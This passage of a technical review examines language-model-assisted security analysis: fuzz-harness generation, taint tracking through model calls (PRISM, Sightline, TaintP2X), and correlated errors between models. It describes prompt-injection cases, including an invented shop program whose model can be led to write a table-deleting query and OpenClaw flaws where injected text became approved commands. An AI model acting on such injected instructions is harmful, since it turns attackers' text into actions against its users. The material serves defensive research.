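Running the harness can therefore settle 12 of the 16 checks, but the model still chooses which ones to probe. It averages 3.8 probes per harness, so most of the 12 go untested. The model also supplies the rules that the probes test. The debugger can show that `config_new` ran before `config_parse`, but the claim that this order is required comes from the model's reading of the headers, comments and code. If the model misses a rule, no probe will test it. When a memory checker reports an error, the agent that wrote the harness decides whether the fault is in the harness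 or the library.

QuartetFuzz checks the last two conditions with a call graph where it has one and with the model's judgment where it doesn't, as in Java and JavaScript projects. According to FuzzingBrain, a senior reviewer signs off on borderline cases because a general-purpose model lacks knowledge of the project and gives different reasons each time it runs.

To measure how much the probes help, Sheng and colleagues chose 100 human-written harnesses that met all four conditions and had several systems, all using Sonnet 4.6, write new ones for the same functions. QuartetFuzz produced 96 harnesses that compiled and reached library code, compared with 74 for PromeFuzz and 64 for OSS-Fuzz-Gen. Its harnesses averaged 17.7% line coverage, the same as the human-written ones. Without probing, QuartetFuzz produced 84 working harnesses, and without the report on calling rules it produced 83. The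 researchers also gave five models a checklist of the conditions and a way to fix compilation errors, but no probes or other analysis tools. The best of these models produced 79 working harnesses.

These figures measure whether a harness works at all, not whether it is correct. Sheng and colleagues didn't score the new harnesses on the four conditions because there is no fully deterministic checker for those conditions. The share of QuartetFuzz's harnesses that are correct is therefore unknown.

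### What the 4.8% counts

The researchers ran QuartetFuzz on 23 projects and sent their maintainers 42 bug reports. Maintainers fixed 20 of the bugs, confirmed another nine and rejected two reports. They had not yet answered the other 11.

| Projects | Reports | Fixed or confirmed | Rejected | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 chosen with maintainers or a sponsor | 24 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| 11 others | 18 | 7 | 0 | 11 |
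| Total | 42 | 29 | 2 | 11 |

The paper reports a false-positive rate of 4.8% (2 of 42), which counts every unanswered report as correct. Among the 31 resolved reports, the rate is 6.5% (2 of 31). With so few reports, the true rate could be from about 1% to 21%. In the first group, where maintainers answered every report, the rate was 8.3% (2 of 24). The evidence for that group is fairly strong, since a sponsor also reviewed the bugs and paid $120,000 in bounties for them.

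The rate applies to the reports QuartetFuzz sent, not to the crashes its harnesses caused. The 115 harnesses initially caused 81 crashes. The model attributed 44 of these (54%) to harness errors and repaired the harnesses. The audit described below found another 14 false crashes, which brings the paper's total of blocked false crashes to 58. Sheng and colleagues don't report checking whether any of the 44 came from bugs in the library. If any did, the model's repairs may have hidden those bugs.

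An accepted report doesn't always describe a vulnerability either. The maintainers of FlatBuffers, a library for storing structured data, fixed an overflow that the team had reported, but they decided it wasn't a vulnerability because users must make sure that the data comes from a trusted source. This bug appears to be among the 20 that the paper lists as fixed.

In a separate run that began in April 2026, FuzzingBrain generated 472 harnesses for the Chromium browser and its libraries in two weeks. Maintainers accepted 16 of the 30 resulting reports, rejected three (16% of the 19 resolved) and hadn't yet answered 11. Some of these bugs are also among the 42 above, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

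FuzzingBrain attributes all three rejections to a misunderstanding of what the maintainers consider a threat. In one report, V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine, used memory after freeing it. The crash was real and the harness called a public function, but an attacker would need to control a snapshot file that V8's security policy treats as trusted. The four conditions cover which functions a harness may call, not which data an attacker controls. The equivalent mistake in a taint analyzer would be to label the snapshot file as a source of untrusted data.

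To avoid such reports, the team checks crashes against files that FuzzingBrain calls "security proxies". These files record what a library's maintainers trust and cite the project's own documentation for every rule. The team had no such file for V8 at the time. The FlatBuffers file requires callers to verify untrusted data before reading it, so the team reported only the crashes that still happened after verification. This rule also supports the dismissal of the similar `flexbuffers::GetRoot` crash in the previous section. That dismissal had relied only on how one program used the function.

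The team also reproduces each crash outside the harness, using either the library's own command-line tool or a short program that calls only public functions. In the Chromium run, checks after fuzzing removed 52 crashes. Some were duplicates or couldn't be reproduced reliably. Others came from harness faults that adversarial probing had missed, so crashes still need to be checked even when the harness was checked before fuzzing.

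### An audit of 586 existing harnesses

False crashes from model-written harnesses are hard to judge without knowing how often people make similar mistakes. Sheng and colleagues used QuartetFuzz to check 586 harnesses from 70 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz. Most were written by maintainers or experienced contributors and had been running for years. The audit covered only the first two conditions because a library's developers may have good reasons to test internal functions.

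The model suggested a repair for each suspected fault, and the researchers submitted it only if it did not reduce coverage in a one-minute run. They reported 53 violations, in at most 9% of the harnesses. Maintainers confirmed 45 of them and had fixed 35. The researchers withdrew one further report after a maintainer explained that the code was already safe. The audit cost about $720.

The confirmed violations suggest that roughly 8% of these harnesses were faulty. The true share is probably higher, because the model can overlook faults and the audit dropped cases that it couldn't repair without losing coverage. The figure covers mature harnesses that people had already reviewed, not first drafts. The audit also doesn't test the conditions independently, since Sheng and colleagues derived them from problems in the same 586 harnesses. The maintainers' acceptance of the repairs is better evidence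 that the conditions matter.

Of the 35 repaired harnesses, 14 had caused false crashes. The other 21 had mostly been testing too little, and the median repair among them raised coverage by 25%. Each comparison used a single one-minute run, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

Two of the repairs exposed bugs in the libraries themselves. A harness for OpenSSL called functions in the wrong order, so the encryption code it was meant to test never ran. Once the researchers corrected the order, the fuzzer found within seconds that OpenSSL's code for the old DES cipher could read past the end of a buffer. The flaw was more than 25 years old, but OSS-Fuzz started only in 2016, so the harness can't have hidden it for all that time. The paper estimates the flaw's severity as high, but FuzzingBrain's own list of findings rates it as low.

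The other bug was a memory leak in tidy-html5, a library that cleans up web pages. The harness had left out a required call, and adding it exposed the leak. The repaired harness would still be at fault by the first formula above, although the leak is in the library.

### How maintainers responded

Sheng and colleagues also contacted the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects to offer AI-generated harnesses and bug reports. Of these, 58% never replied, 24% were receptive and 10% refused outright. These figures correspond to 29, 12 and five projects if all three are shares of the 50, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the last two are shares of only those who replied.

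The maintainers who answered worried mainly about false reports, because earlier automated tools had sent them many convincing reports of crashes that turned out to be caused by the harness. Amusuo and colleagues warn that such reports damage trust in both the system and the people who run it. The greatest concern in FuzzingBrain is that maintainers will start closing automated reports unread, including those about real bugs.

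Good results can persuade some maintainers to use a tool's output. OpenSSL adopted QuartetFuzz's rewrite of one of its harnesses, and the developers of libwebp, an image library, used another rewrite as a reference when improving their own harness. The developers of PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, added inputs that had caused crashes to their regular tests.

### OGHarn: trial and error without a language model

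Sherman and Nagy show in *No Harness, No Problem* that their system, OGHarn, can avoid false crashes without a language model. OGHarn reads only a C library's header files, which list its functions and types. It combines calls into candidate harnesses, then compiles and runs each one and measures how its coverage changes. It keeps the candidates that pass and changes them further, much as a fuzzer does with its inputs. For many libraries, this takes as little as an hour.

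Running a candidate harness can reveal rules that the headers don't state. In Sherman and Nagy's example from libGEOS, a geometry library, a harness generated by the older tool Hopper creates an object and frees it twice. The second free causes a crash on any input, so a trial run is enough to reject the harness.

On 20 libraries, OGHarn produced 1,452 harnesses that found 41 new bugs. Developers confirmed all 41 and fixed 40, and Sherman and Nagy report no false crashes. Hopper found 10 of the new bugs, and between 40% and 100% of its crashes were false. OGHarn's median coverage was 14% higher than that of harnesses written by the libraries' developers. Those harnesses found 11 new bugs, but there were only 33 of them.

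None of OGHarn's 41 reports were false, compared with two of QuartetFuzz's 31, but a difference this small could be due to chance. The two systems also worked on different sets of libraries, and neither study compares them directly.

Trial runs are worse at catching harnesses that test too little. The faulty libyaml harness compiled, ran without crashing and reached some new code, so it would probably have passed all three of OGHarn's tests. It never called the emitter, but noticing this requires knowing what the harness was meant to test. QuartetFuzz's agents try to establish that before they write any code. A filter based on trial runs can also discard a correct harness if a bug in the library makes it crash immediately.

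## PRISM: specifying what a language model call does to untrusted text

Many programs now call a language model while they run, inserting text into a prompt and acting on the answer. A taint analyzer needs a flow summary for this call, as it does for any function whose code it can't examine. But the model has no source code that shows what it does with the text, and it may repeat a piece of text in one answer and ignore it in the next.

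This invented program lets customers ask questions about a shop's database:

```python
1  persona = profile["persona"]
2  question = request.args["question"]
3  prompt = f"You are {persona}. Write one SQL query to answer: {question}"
4  sql = ask_model(prompt)
5  database.execute(sql)
```

Instead of asking a question, a visitor could type an instruction to delete a table, and the model might write a query that does so. Prompt injection means putting instructions into text that a model will read. Line 2 contains a source and line 5 contains a sink, but the path between them runs through `ask_model`.

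If the analyzer assumes that nothing passes through the model, it reports no paths through it, but if it assumes that everything does, it reports a path from every value in the prompt, including values that don't affect the model's output. PRISM's main test used 353 pairs of an inserted value and a sink, and human reviewers judged 110 of them exploitable. The first assumption misses all 110, while the second finds them but adds 243 false alerts.

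OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, has the same gap. Its language model can use tools, including one that runs commands on the user's computer, and the user can permanently approve a program. GitHub's *GHSA-GWQP-86Q6-W47G* (2026) describes a flaw in these approvals, CVE-2026-22175. It involved BusyBox, a program that contains many others, including a shell that can run any command. If a user permanently approved a command that ran through BusyBox, OpenClaw recorded the approval for BusyBox instead of for that command. Other commands could then run through BusyBox without approval. But an attacker's message can exploit this flaw only if the model turns the message into a command, and OpenClaw's code doesn't show whether the model will.

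### From labels to a flow summary

Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, present PRISM, which produces a flow summary for each place where a program calls a model. They write the call as

```
o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ])
```

where T is the prompt template, p₁ to pₙ are the inserted values, M is the model and o is its output. The summary must state which of the values flow to o. PRISM treats M as a black box and decides by comparing each value with the output of one call.

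It does this with 25 labels, which combine five levels of preservation with three kinds of output: ordinary language, structured data such as JSON, and code or commands.

| Level | What survives in the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The wording | The answer repeats a phrase from the question |
| 3 | The meaning | The answer rewords a bug report |
| 2 | The main points | A long document becomes a two-sentence summary |
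| 1 | A single signal | A product review becomes a score of 4 |
| 0 | Nothing | A general instruction leaves no trace |

A value can have several labels. Let L(p) be the labels of value p, and let N be the set of labels that mean "no flow": *Ignored*, *Missing Context*, *Missing Capabilities* and *Policy Refusal*. The summary is then

```
p does not flow to o   if L(p) ⊆ N
p flows to o           otherwise
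```

One label outside N is enough to count as a flow, even if the model reduces a review to a single digit. This rule is cautious, and it means the finer distinctions between levels 1 and 4 do not affect the summary.

In the shop program, suppose that `persona` is "a friendly shop assistant" and `question` is "Which customers bought tea in May?" The model answers:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT customer FROM orders
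WHERE item = 'tea' AND month = 5;
```

`question` would get the labels *Keyword Echo*, because "tea" appears in the output, and *Code Snippet*, because the model turned the question into code. Neither label is in N, so `question` flows to the output. `persona` had no visible effect on the output, so it would get only *Ignored*. The analyzer therefore reports the path from `question` to the database and drops the one from `persona`.

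That second decision is a mistake if customers can edit their own profiles, because a persona that ends with an instruction to delete a table could well change the query. In that case, the summary is wrong about the program even though it is built on a label that correctly describes this call.

### Who labeled what

PRISM's data come from Python projects on GitHub. Running the projects would have required their keys, servers and users, so the researchers had a language model read the code, find the language model calls and invent a plausible value for each placeholder in the prompts. A model then answered the completed prompts. This produced 8,119 pairs, each containing an inserted value and an output, and models from three families labeled them.

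The labelers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.77. Kappa corrects for the agreement that labelers would reach by chance:

```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

In a simplified case where the only verdicts are "flow" and "no flow" and every labeler chooses "flow" 85% of the time, two labelers would agree by chance on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the pairs. If they agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.76. Fleiss' version averages agreement over every combination of two labelers, so it works for three or more. A kappa of 0.77 is high, but disagreement on 6% of the pairs is a lot when only 15% get "no flow", the only verdict that removes an alert.

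Agreement between the models and human experts was slightly lower, at 0.72. Agreement among models can't reveal mistakes they all make.

### What the 81.7% measures

The main test used 62 Python files that contain a dangerous operation. Three human reviewers set the ground truth for the 353 pairs by majority vote, without seeing PRISM's labels. They judged whether an attacker with full control of the value could influence the sink through the model's answer. Agreement among the reviewers was 0.765 (kappa), so people also find some of these cases hard.

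| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Assume that everything flows | 47.5% |
| Ask a language model to judge from the code | 62.8% |
| PRISM | 81.7% |

PRISM's score corresponds to 7 missed flows and 39 false ones, a recall of 94% and a precision of 73%. The paper's text instead gives 17 of each, which would make the F1 84.5%. The 110 real flows come from only 22 files, and 44 of them come from just five files, so the 353 pairs provide less evidence than 353 independent pairs would.

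It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the labels. They cover only the step from the inserted value to the model's answer. A second language model then reads the code and decides whether the answer reaches the sink. An earlier version of the paper used 24 labels and reported an F1 of 92.3% on a test of the same size. In that version, the labels ruled out 41 of the 353 pairs, 39 of them correctly, and Claude Opus 4.6 then rejected 214 of the remaining 312.

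Opus's prompt named the sink but not the inserted value, so only the labels could separate `persona` from `question`. But Xu, Meng and colleagues didn't report a test of this second step without the labels. F1 would have been about 78% if Opus had accepted all 39 harmless pairs that the labels removed, and at least 92% if it had rejected them all. The labels therefore added between nothing and about 15 points to F1 in that version.

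The two pairs that the labels wrongly ruled out are the more serious errors, because they would make an analysis miss real flows. In the paper's example, a general instruction subtly influenced the style of the generated code, but the labeler marked it *Ignored*. Two errors in 41 pairs is about 5%, though with such a small sample the true rate could be as high as 17%.

### The six OpenClaw cases

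PRISM also classified six OpenClaw vulnerabilities correctly before and after their fixes. The paper refers to all six as CVEs, although its earlier version gives CVE numbers for only two and describes the others as prompt injection issues. Before the fixes, PRISM labeled the attacker's text *Content Expansion* in all six cases, which means the model built new content from it. After the fixes, PRISM labeled the text *Ignored* in five cases and *Policy Refusal* in one.

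The vulnerable half of this test was easy. The researchers had tried to reproduce all the closed prompt injection issues in OpenClaw's repository with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and kept the six that still worked. In each of these, they had already seen the model act on the attacker's text, so there was little doubt that the text should be labeled as influencing the output.

The fixed version of CVE-2026-22175 is the case with *Policy Refusal*. According to the paper, the patch causes the model to refuse, but GitHub's advisory describes a change only to the code that recognizes wrapped commands and stores approvals. That code should stop a command after the model has written it, so it gives the model no obvious reason to refuse. A correct specification would keep the flow through the model and list the repaired approval check as a sanitizer. PRISM's verdict of "safe" matches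 the expected answer, but it seems to be based on the model's refusal rather than the repaired check. The model may have refused by chance, or because of how the researchers set up the patched case.

The expected answer is itself questionable. OSV's *CVE-2026-43530*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a related weakness in how OpenClaw approved BusyBox commands. It affected versions from 2026.2.23, the release that fixed the first flaw, until 2026.4.12. If an analyzer used a summary in which the model refuses such requests, it would stop tracking the attacker's text at the model call and could not report a faulty approval check further on.

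### Plausible inputs and hostile ones

PRISM's labels describe what a model did with a value that another model considered plausible, so a different plausible value might have led to a different label. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by two of PRISM's developers and others, tested this by having other models invent new values for 100 pairs, then regenerating and relabeling the outputs. The verdict stayed the same for 96% to 98% of the pairs.

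The new values were meant to be realistic, so this is good evidence about ordinary use but weak evidence about the unusual text an attacker would write to take control of the model. PRISM's ground truth does concern an attacker, but the reviewers judged each case from the code, the prompt and an ordinary output, without attacking the programs. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and Backes, 2026) found that real applications were more vulnerable to prompt injection than the ones used in research, and that simple attack instructions were more effective than complex ones. A value that the model normally disregards may therefore be quite easy to exploit.

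One call also can't prove that a piece of text will never affect the output. Most language models are transformers, which use attention to move information between positions in a text. Each of a model's many attention heads assigns weights that determine how much one position draws on each of the others. Xu, Li and colleagues prove that a head can give a value almost no weight in a recorded call even though a different value in its place would change the output. In their example, the weight is about 0.000000002 for the recorded value and almost 1 for the other. They compare this to a branch that an ordinary program didn't take during a test run. They found no real flow with such a low weight in their data, but the proof shows that one is possible.

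The labels also depend on the version of the model. Xu, Meng and colleagues could no longer reproduce some OpenClaw attacks, which they attribute to safety training in newer models. The flow could return if a user switched to a model with weaker safeguards, so anyone relying on *Policy Refusal* has to redo the labels for each new model. The Sightline paper reports a cost of 4.1 cents per pair for each labeler, so having three models relabel PRISM's 8,119 pairs would cost about $1,000, plus the cost of generating new outputs.

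Xu, Meng and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's summaries are sound only relative to the labels. If a value flows to the output but all its labels are in N, the summary omits the flow. Amazon's checker could prove that a summary covers every run of a Go function, whereas PRISM's only evidence is agreement between labelers and a Good–Turing estimate. That estimate is the chance that the next behavior will be of a new kind, calculated from the kinds seen only once. It came to 0.09%, which suggests that the 25 labels cover nearly everything models do with ordinary inputs, but it doesn't measure how often a labeler picks the wrong label.

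### Prompts as sinks, answers as sources

Other analyzers avoid specifying what happens inside the model. Psalm, an analyzer for PHP, can treat the prompt as a sink. Psalm's *TaintedLlmPrompt* documents the alert that appears whenever user input can reach a prompt. This specification is simple and doesn't depend on the model's behavior. But chatbots put user input into prompts by design, so nearly all of them would trigger the alert, whether their answers go to a screen or to a shell.

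*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the model's answer as a source. It lists 236 sinks and 97 functions that call language models. Applications often wrap such calls in their own functions, so TaintP2X uses DeepSeek-V3 to look for these wrappers and add them to the list. The same model then removes alerts if its checks find a sanitizer along the path or show that a user cannot influence the prompt. In the shop program, TaintP2X would report that the model's answer reaches the database, but would not determine whether `persona` or `question` is responsible.

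TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities. He and colleagues also ran it on 4,772 GitHub projects and added its parts one at a time:

| Configuration | Paths reported | Real | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed functions only | 218 | 79 | 139 |
| With wrappers found by the model | 263 | 95 | 168 |
| With the model's check of each path | 132 | 85 | 47 |
| With the model's check of the prompt | 114 | 78 | 36 |

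The wrappers exposed 16 more real paths. The two checks raised precision from 36% to 68% but removed 17 of the 95 real paths. The paper reports only four real paths as wrongly removed, which doesn't fit its other figures. Developers have confirmed seven of the vulnerabilities and fixed five, a small part of the results.

Agents are harder to analyze because text can reach a dangerous operation by many routes. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) lists retrieved documents, stored memories, tool outputs and messages from other agents among the things that can affect what an agent does. Its system, AgentSecGraph, analyzes an agent's code for these dependencies. A summary of a single model call covers only one step of such a route, and PRISM's developers have left chained calls to future work.

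### Tracking the text while the agent runs

Some systems track untrusted text while the agent runs. FIDES labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality, and gives the model's output the labels of everything in the prompt. Under this "everything flows" assumption, FIDES won't lose track of an attacker's text at the model call, but after a few steps almost everything the agent handles may count as untrusted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, reports that CaMeL separates an agent's control flow from its data flow and restricts how outside data can influence the agent's actions. Neither system relies on a second model to judge what the first did with its input.

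NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), examines recordings of agents after they have run. It looks for untrusted text that the agent has reworded, used to choose its next action, or stored for a later session.

Sightline tries to reduce the excess caution of systems like FIDES without querying another model about each call. It runs the model once over a recorded prompt and answer, and measures the attention from the answer to each inserted value. A simple classifier turns these measurements into a score, and Sightline drops the flows with the lowest scores. If a company keeps its model's internals private, Sightline can run an open model over the same prompt and answer instead.

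The cutoff comes with a statistical guarantee. Suppose Xu, Li and colleagues set it at the tenth-lowest score among 1,000 real flows, each drawn from a different group of related repositories. If a new group resembles the first 1,000, a real flow drawn from it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,001 flows. The chance that it falls below the cutoff is then at most 10 in 1,001, or about 1%. With this setting, Sightline missed about 1% of real flows on four open models and removed 44% to 66% of the false ones. The median time per call was 0.12 to 0.2 seconds, depending on the model.

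Three language models supplied the labels behind these figures, so the 1% also depends on their judgment. In a separate test, the researchers placed unique names, numbers and addresses in prompts and kept the 476 answers that repeated them word for word, which proves a flow without any labeler. Sightline reported all 476, though verbatim copies are probably among the easiest flows to detect.

Sightline's main advantage over PRISM is that it evaluates each call separately. In a live system, it would examine the attacker's actual text, whereas PRISM's labels rely on a harmless substitute. But a developer looking for flaws before release doesn't have the attacker's text yet.

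An attacker could still break the guarantee by writing text unlike anything in the calibration data. Xu, Li and colleagues tested Sightline on recordings of an agent under attack in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, and none of the 34 calls that carried out an attack got past a policy that blocks risky actions based on untrusted data. With only 34 calls, the true miss rate could be as high as 10%. AgentDojo also dates from 2024, so its attacks can't have been designed to evade Sightline.

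## When models write, filter and grade the same analysis

PRISM uses language models to label what another language model does, so a misunderstanding common to both can go unnoticed. Similar loops run through most of the systems described so far, and they take four forms:

- A model writes the specification and then decides which of the resulting alerts are real.
- A model supplies the answers that researchers use to score the analysis.
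- The model's training data included the vulnerabilities or specification entries used to test it.
- Models write the software, and analyzers then check it with specifications that models also wrote.

One mistaken belief can affect every step. Suppose a model adds this helper to the `ping` page from the ten-line example:

```python
def make_safe(host):
    return host.replace(";", "")

os.system("ping -c 1 " + make_safe(host))
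```

The helper stops `example.com; reboot` but not `example.com && reboot`. A model that treats removing semicolons as sufficient might write the helper and later list it as a sanitizer. If it left the helper off the list, it could still dismiss the resulting alert and then, as the grader, mark the dismissal as correct.

### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose a writer and a reviewer each go through the same full list of methods, and each misses a share p of the real sinks. If r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

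```
p² + r · p(1 − p)
```

The first term is what both would miss if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap. GPT-4 missed about 13% of CodeQL's sinks in the IRIS study, so take p = 0.13:

| Correlation r | Sinks that both miss | Writer's misses that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 87% |
| 0.3 | 5.1% | 61% |
| 0.6 | 8.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 13% | 0% |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a version for two models with different error rates, p₁ and p₂:

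```
p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))
```

The same applies to spurious sinks. Suppose the writer wrongly lists 1% of harmless methods as sinks, and the reviewer would wrongly accept 10% of all harmless methods. If their errors are independent, the reviewer lets through 10% of the writer's spurious sinks. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, it lets through about 70%. When errors are rare, a correlation that looks low can therefore let most of them through review.

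These calculations assume that the reviewer sees every method. A triage step, such as IRIS's filter, usually receives only the paths that the analyzer reports. If the specification has no entry for `os.system`, the analyzer reports no path to it for the triage model to judge. Even a perfect triage model would therefore leave all 13% of the sinks missing. Triage can remove the effects of spurious entries, but finding missing ones requires rechecking the methods that the writer left out.

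### How often models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

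The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't measure how many there were, so it is not the r in the formula. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a method is a sink, two wrong answers are always the same, so the figure would be 100% even if the models' errors were independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r itself. Nine models from seven developers judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the first implies the second. On the main set of 1,000 items, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. At 0.39, two sink reviewers with p = 0.13 would both miss 6.1%. Kohli also calculated how many independent votes k correlated ones are worth:

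```
k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)  =  9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)  ≈  2.2
```

Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and when they were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so some of these errors are matters of opinion. What counts as a sink can also be a matter of opinion. Merlin's developers, for example, couldn't settle 127 entries.

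Choosing models from different developers may help less than hoped. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows why the effect is small. At p = 0.13, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 only reduces the share of sinks that both models miss from 5.8% to 4.6%.

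Correlation can be much higher on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of this is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone gives every forecaster a similar error. Leaked answers don't seem to explain the correlation, since it was 0.78 after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

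The closest evidence on programming comes from Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and combined several programs by majority vote. Combining five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault, so comparing test results can make models look more independent than they are.

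Pairwise correlations also can't determine how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics benchmark, but that at least one model correctly answered each of the 130 questions in graduate-level science. A result from one subject may therefore be a poor guide to security specifications.

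*Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that each model found some vulnerabilities that the others missed. In *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, Zibaeirad (2025) combined several models and got accuracy 10% to 12% above the average individual model's, but the combination missed more flaws in detection tasks. A vote can discard a sink that only one model recognized. Keeping every entry that any model proposes, as SemTaint does with its three runs, preserves such sinks but leaves more spurious entries for triage.

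None of these studies covers specifications, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often two models omit the same source or sink. The data for such a measurement may already exist. For *Artemis* (2025), a system that finds flaws in PHP programs, researchers classified 7,406 library functions by hand and found 44 sources and 40 sinks. Comparing which of these entries several models omit would estimate r directly, but only roughly, because a model that misses 13% of the 84 entries misses only 11.

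Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no hand-made labels and instead asks two models about a statement and its opposite. For a specification, these could be "untrusted data is dangerous here" and "untrusted data is harmless here". If both models accept both statements, both must be wrong about one of them. In their experiments, the test exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. But if both models consistently call a real sink harmless, they don't contradict themselves, so the test can't detect the omission.

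### Models judging their own output

A model can often find faults in its own code when asked. *Broken by Default* (2026) used the solver Z3 to prove that pieces of model-written code were vulnerable, then had each model review its own. The models recognized 70 of 89 pieces as vulnerable and missed 19 (21%). All 89 were vulnerable, so the test doesn't show how often the models would have flagged safe code as vulnerable. CodeQL's extended security queries flagged none of the code.

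Research on "self-preference" examines whether models favor text they wrote. According to *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), the bias is clearest when a model scores free-form writing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies confused self-preference with differences in quality, since a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. Self-preference is probably a minor problem in alert triage, because the model mostly reads other people's code. The greater risk is that the model misunderstands a function in the same way when it writes the specification and when it triages the alerts, which could happen even without self-preference.

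*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 model-written programs, tutorials and scripts with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a model from another developer together found 56.7%, but this wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models. The gain could therefore come from using a better reviewer and not just a different one. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

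### How well triage works

BugLens, which Li, Zhang and colleagues present in *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*, is among the most successful triage systems. It first assumes that an attacker fully controls the tainted value and asks a model whether this could do any harm. This removes alerts about harmless operations without relying on the program's checks. For the remaining alerts, the model collects the checks that the value passes through and works out when each one applies. In one example from the paper, a function caps a number at the size of an array only if a configuration setting is on; otherwise, an attacker's value passes through unchanged.

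The kernel taint analyzer Suture raised 251 alerts on Linux drivers, of which 24 were real. With OpenAI's o3-mini, BugLens kept all 24 and only nine of the false ones, which raised precision from 0.10 to 0.72. An earlier review, partly by hand, had wrongly dismissed four of the 24, which Li, Zhang and colleagues found while examining the alerts that BugLens had kept. A real bug dismissed by both BugLens and the earlier review would still count as a false alert, so the perfect recall covers only known bugs.

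Results also varied greatly between models. The researchers tested six on 120 of the alerts, 22 of them real, and compared BugLens with simply asking whether each alert was a vulnerability:

| Model | BugLens: real bugs lost (of 22) | BugLens: false alerts kept (of 98) | Simple question: real bugs lost | Simple question: false alerts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0 | 3 | 18 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 23 |
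| o1 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 2 | 1 | 51 |

The procedure that worked so well with o3-mini lost more real bugs with Gemini and Claude than the simple question did. Li, Zhang and colleagues think these models became overconfident when they found a check, and treated it as effective. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but a triage procedure that works well with one model could still work badly with a new one.

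*Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM4PFA, which checks whether a program can follow the reported path. A model infers which values each variable can have and translates the path's conditions into constraints. Z3 then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. If none exist, LLM4PFA dismisses the alert.

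On 364 warnings about the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and the video library Libav, LLM4PFA removed 72% to 96% of the false alerts, depending on the type of bug, and lost three of 45 real bugs. With so few bugs, the true loss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. All 45 were null-pointer bugs, the type for which it removed 72% of false alerts. The test included no real bugs of the other two types, so it does not show how many of those LLM4PFA would lose.

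In a later test on private code at the Chinese technology company Tencent, LLM4PFA removed more false alerts but also lost more real bugs. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 433 alerts that two rounds of human review had sorted into 328 false alerts and 105 real bugs. With four models, LLM4PFA removed 94% to 98% of the false alerts and lost 12% to 25% of the real bugs. It cost at most 12 cents per alert, while a person needed 10 to 20 minutes.

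These losses add to those from the specification. If a specification contains 87% of the sinks and triage keeps 75% to 88% of the real alerts, only 65% to 77% of the vulnerabilities remain after both steps, even with a perfect list of sources.

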